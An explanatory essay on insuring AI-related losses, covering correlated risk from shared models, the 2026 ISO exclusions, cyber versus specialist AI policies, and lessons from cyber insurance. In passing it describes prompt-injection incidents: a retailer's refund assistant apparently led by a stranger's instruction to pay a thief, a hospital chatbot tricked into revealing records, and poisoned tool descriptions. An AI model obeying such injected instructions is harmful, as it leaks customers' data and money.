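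Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy cover and the insurer can't tell them apart from the rest. Suppose half of the shops expect to lose $2,000 a year and the other half $10,000. If the insurer charges everyone the average, $6,000, the lower-risk shops will mostly go without insurance, leaving the insurer mainly with customers who cost it $10,000 each. Akerlof's market for lemons has the same problem, except that there the sellers know more than the buyers.

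The differences between AI systems are large enough to matter to insurers. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against the worst model more than a hundred times as often as against the best. An insurer can ask which model a business uses, but it can't easily see how the business has set it up. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

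The hardest problem for insurers is correlated loss, in which many customers lose money at the same time for the same reason. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 5% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 50 claims a year, costing $5 million, and will almost never see more than 75. Premiums of $7,500 per shop would cover the claims in nearly every year. Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds an email that fools it at every shop. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but about one year in twenty costs $100 million.

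The insurer would need another $92.5 million in reserve in case the bad year came first. If investors wanted a 10% return on that money, each shop's premium would rise by about $9,250, more than doubling.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a flaw in one provider's models could affect many businesses at once. They add that such a flaw may not reach every customer, because many software developers keep a backup provider and providers can correct flaws quickly. No attack exploiting a shared flaw has yet caused a major loss. Leung and colleagues found no product that would protect insurers against many claims from one provider's failure. Insurers can pass on hurricane losses by selling bonds that pay out when a storm reaches a certain strength, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for a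 model failure.

Insurers mostly deal with correlated loss by setting low limits and excluding failures that start with the model's provider. The exclusion is hard to apply because, according to Trout and colleagues, it is often impossible to tell without proper logs whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) finds that under current practice, a loss caused by an AI system cannot be reliably reconstructed and matched to a policy. Since many customers have no right to see their supplier's logs, the retailer could pay premiums for years and then be unable to show that its loss qualified.

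### The exclusions of January 2026

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, the ordinary business policy that pays if, for example, a customer slips on a wet floor or a shop's advertisement defames a rival.

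Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three exclusion clauses. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. Its text, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to any harm "arising out of" a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. That definition does not distinguish between a chatbot that drafts birthday messages and an agent that controls a building's heating.

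W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional advisers. It rules out claims over any use or development of AI, and even over a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else's material came from AI.

It's unclear how many policies contain AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's versions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that several insurers have filed their own with regulators but say they have no current plans to use them. Customers can also push back, because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive.

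Lam argues that an insurer unable to exclude a new risk might refuse the customer altogether. This is a fair point, since the retailer still needs cover for ordinary risks such as wet floors. But many policies before 2026 didn't mention AI, and their holders may not notice that a renewal has reduced their cover.

### Which policy would pay for the weekend theft

The ISO clauses would make little difference to the retailer's insurance for the weekend theft, because nobody was hurt, nothing was damaged, and many general liability policies already excluded data leaks. The retailer would rely mainly on its cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, and on its fraud cover.

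| Loss | Most likely cover | What might prevent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid to the thief, $18,000 | Crime or payment fraud | The assistant had authority to pay refunds, and no employee was deceived |
| Investigation and letters, $25,000 | Cyber | The thief never broke into a computer |
| Profit lost afterwards, $30,000 | Business interruption, within the cyber policy | Customers left, but no system stopped working |
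| Time spent by the 2,000 people, $40,000 | Liability, within the cyber policy | Few of them are likely to claim |

Leung and colleagues expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for prompt injection, because stolen data fits their wording even when the attacker got in through a language model. Specialist AI policies would add cover for the model's own mistakes. The forecast relies on insurers' marketing, since few contracts are public and no leading court case has tested the wording.

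Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* notes that cyber policies are usually written with an intruder in mind, so they may not cover damage a company's own agent does with valid credentials. The refund assistant has elements of both cases, since a stranger gave the instruction and the retailer's own system carried it out. The insurer Chubb suggests that customers ask whether their cyber policy covers prompt injection and whether an exclusion for authorised instructions could block a claim.

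At least one insurer, Coalition, has tried to make its coverage of AI explicit. Its *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) says that its standard cyber policy now defines a security failure to include events specific to AI, partly because customers kept asking about prompt injection. Elsewhere, Coalition gives the example of a hospital that would have to pay for investigators, lawyers and letters to patients after its chatbot was tricked into revealing their records. These are sales materials, but a policy that explicitly covers AI events is much more useful to a policyholder than one that never mentions AI.

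A policy that covers an AI claim may still pay less than its full limit. Infosecurity Magazine describes policies with a $5 million limit that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. That cap wouldn't affect a $73,000 theft but could matter a great deal to a bank. Life Insurance International reports that QBE has set a narrower cap for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model and leave the company with the bill.

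### Specialist cover and its tests

AI-specific policies offered limits of up to $50 million by mid-2026. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured AI developers' promises about how well their models will perform. Its subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which Trout and colleagues compare with three others.

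| Standard | How often it changes | Must the AI system reach a set score? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001, from the international standards body | Every few years | No, though testing is compulsory |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Every few years | No, and testing is only a recommendation |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Not known | No, though testing is compulsory |
| AIUC-1 | Every three months | Yes, in tests repeated every three months |

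Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which they disclose. Even so, a pass mark and frequent retesting suit a risk that changes within months better than a yearly questionnaire, which customers often fill in wrongly. Passing doesn't show that the underlying model is safe, because AIUC-1 leaves out controls for model providers.

Anderson complained that vendors seeking security certification pay the evaluators and choose the least demanding. An insurer that certifies a weak product has to pay the claims, which should make it stricter. This incentive is weaker in the specialist AI market. Leung and colleagues found that most of the sellers, including AIUC and Armilla, are managing general agents, which price and sell policies on behalf of other insurers. Those insurers bear most of the losses, while the agent typically earns a commission on each sale. An agent that approves too many bad risks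 will eventually lose the insurers' backing, but that could take years.

Insurers could also reward simpler precautions. Leung and colleagues argue that insurers should first ask whether an agent can access private data, read strangers' text and communicate externally, as the refund assistant can. They found no insurance product that appears to base its price on this combination. The retailer might therefore get no discount for removing one of the three abilities, even though that is probably its most effective defence.

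### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is more than twenty years old, so it gives the best indication of whether insurers make their customers safer. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues examined more than 235 policies filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California, comparing the losses covered, the questions put to applicants and the pricing formulas. Many insurers charged a flat rate, which would have given customers no discount for improving their defences, or adjusted the rate mainly for a customer's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of security measures.

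In a 2018 study based on insurers' manuals, industry conferences and interviews with people who worked in cyber insurance, the legal scholar Shauhin Talesh found that insurers did a good deal to help customers comply with privacy laws and respond to breaches. A 2021 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, used interviews and workshops and concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

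None of these studies measured whether companies suffered fewer breaches after buying insurance. That would be hard to do, because companies that buy it may already be more careful than others, or may buy it because they have just been attacked.

Trout and colleagues give several reasons for insurers' disappointing record. When insurers compete hard for customers, one that requires multi-factor login loses business to one that doesn't. Insurers also kept their claims data to themselves, so each learned slowly. Premiums did not jump until 2020 and 2021, after a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

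Insurers could also profit without making anyone safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes cyber insurance as consistently profitable, and an insurer can protect its profits by raising prices or covering less. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. Customers therefore have a strong reason to be careful, but the insurer has little reason to help prevent the uncovered 72%.

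Insurers reply that the market has changed. Trout's report, whose co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, says that insurers now agree on minimum precautions such as multi-factor login. Insurers can also scan a customer's systems from outside in minutes, and since 2021 several large ones have pooled their claims data. These changes make it more likely that careless customers pay more, but they are evidence of stricter requirements, not of fewer breaches.

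The report's most encouraging precedent comes from medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers began sharing their claims with anaesthetists, who used them to work out safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment probably contributed, and anaesthetists had no opponent who kept changing tactics. Pooled claims about prompt injection would go out of date much faster, but insurers could still use them to learn which designs, such as an assistant with no limit on refunds, lead to the largest losses.
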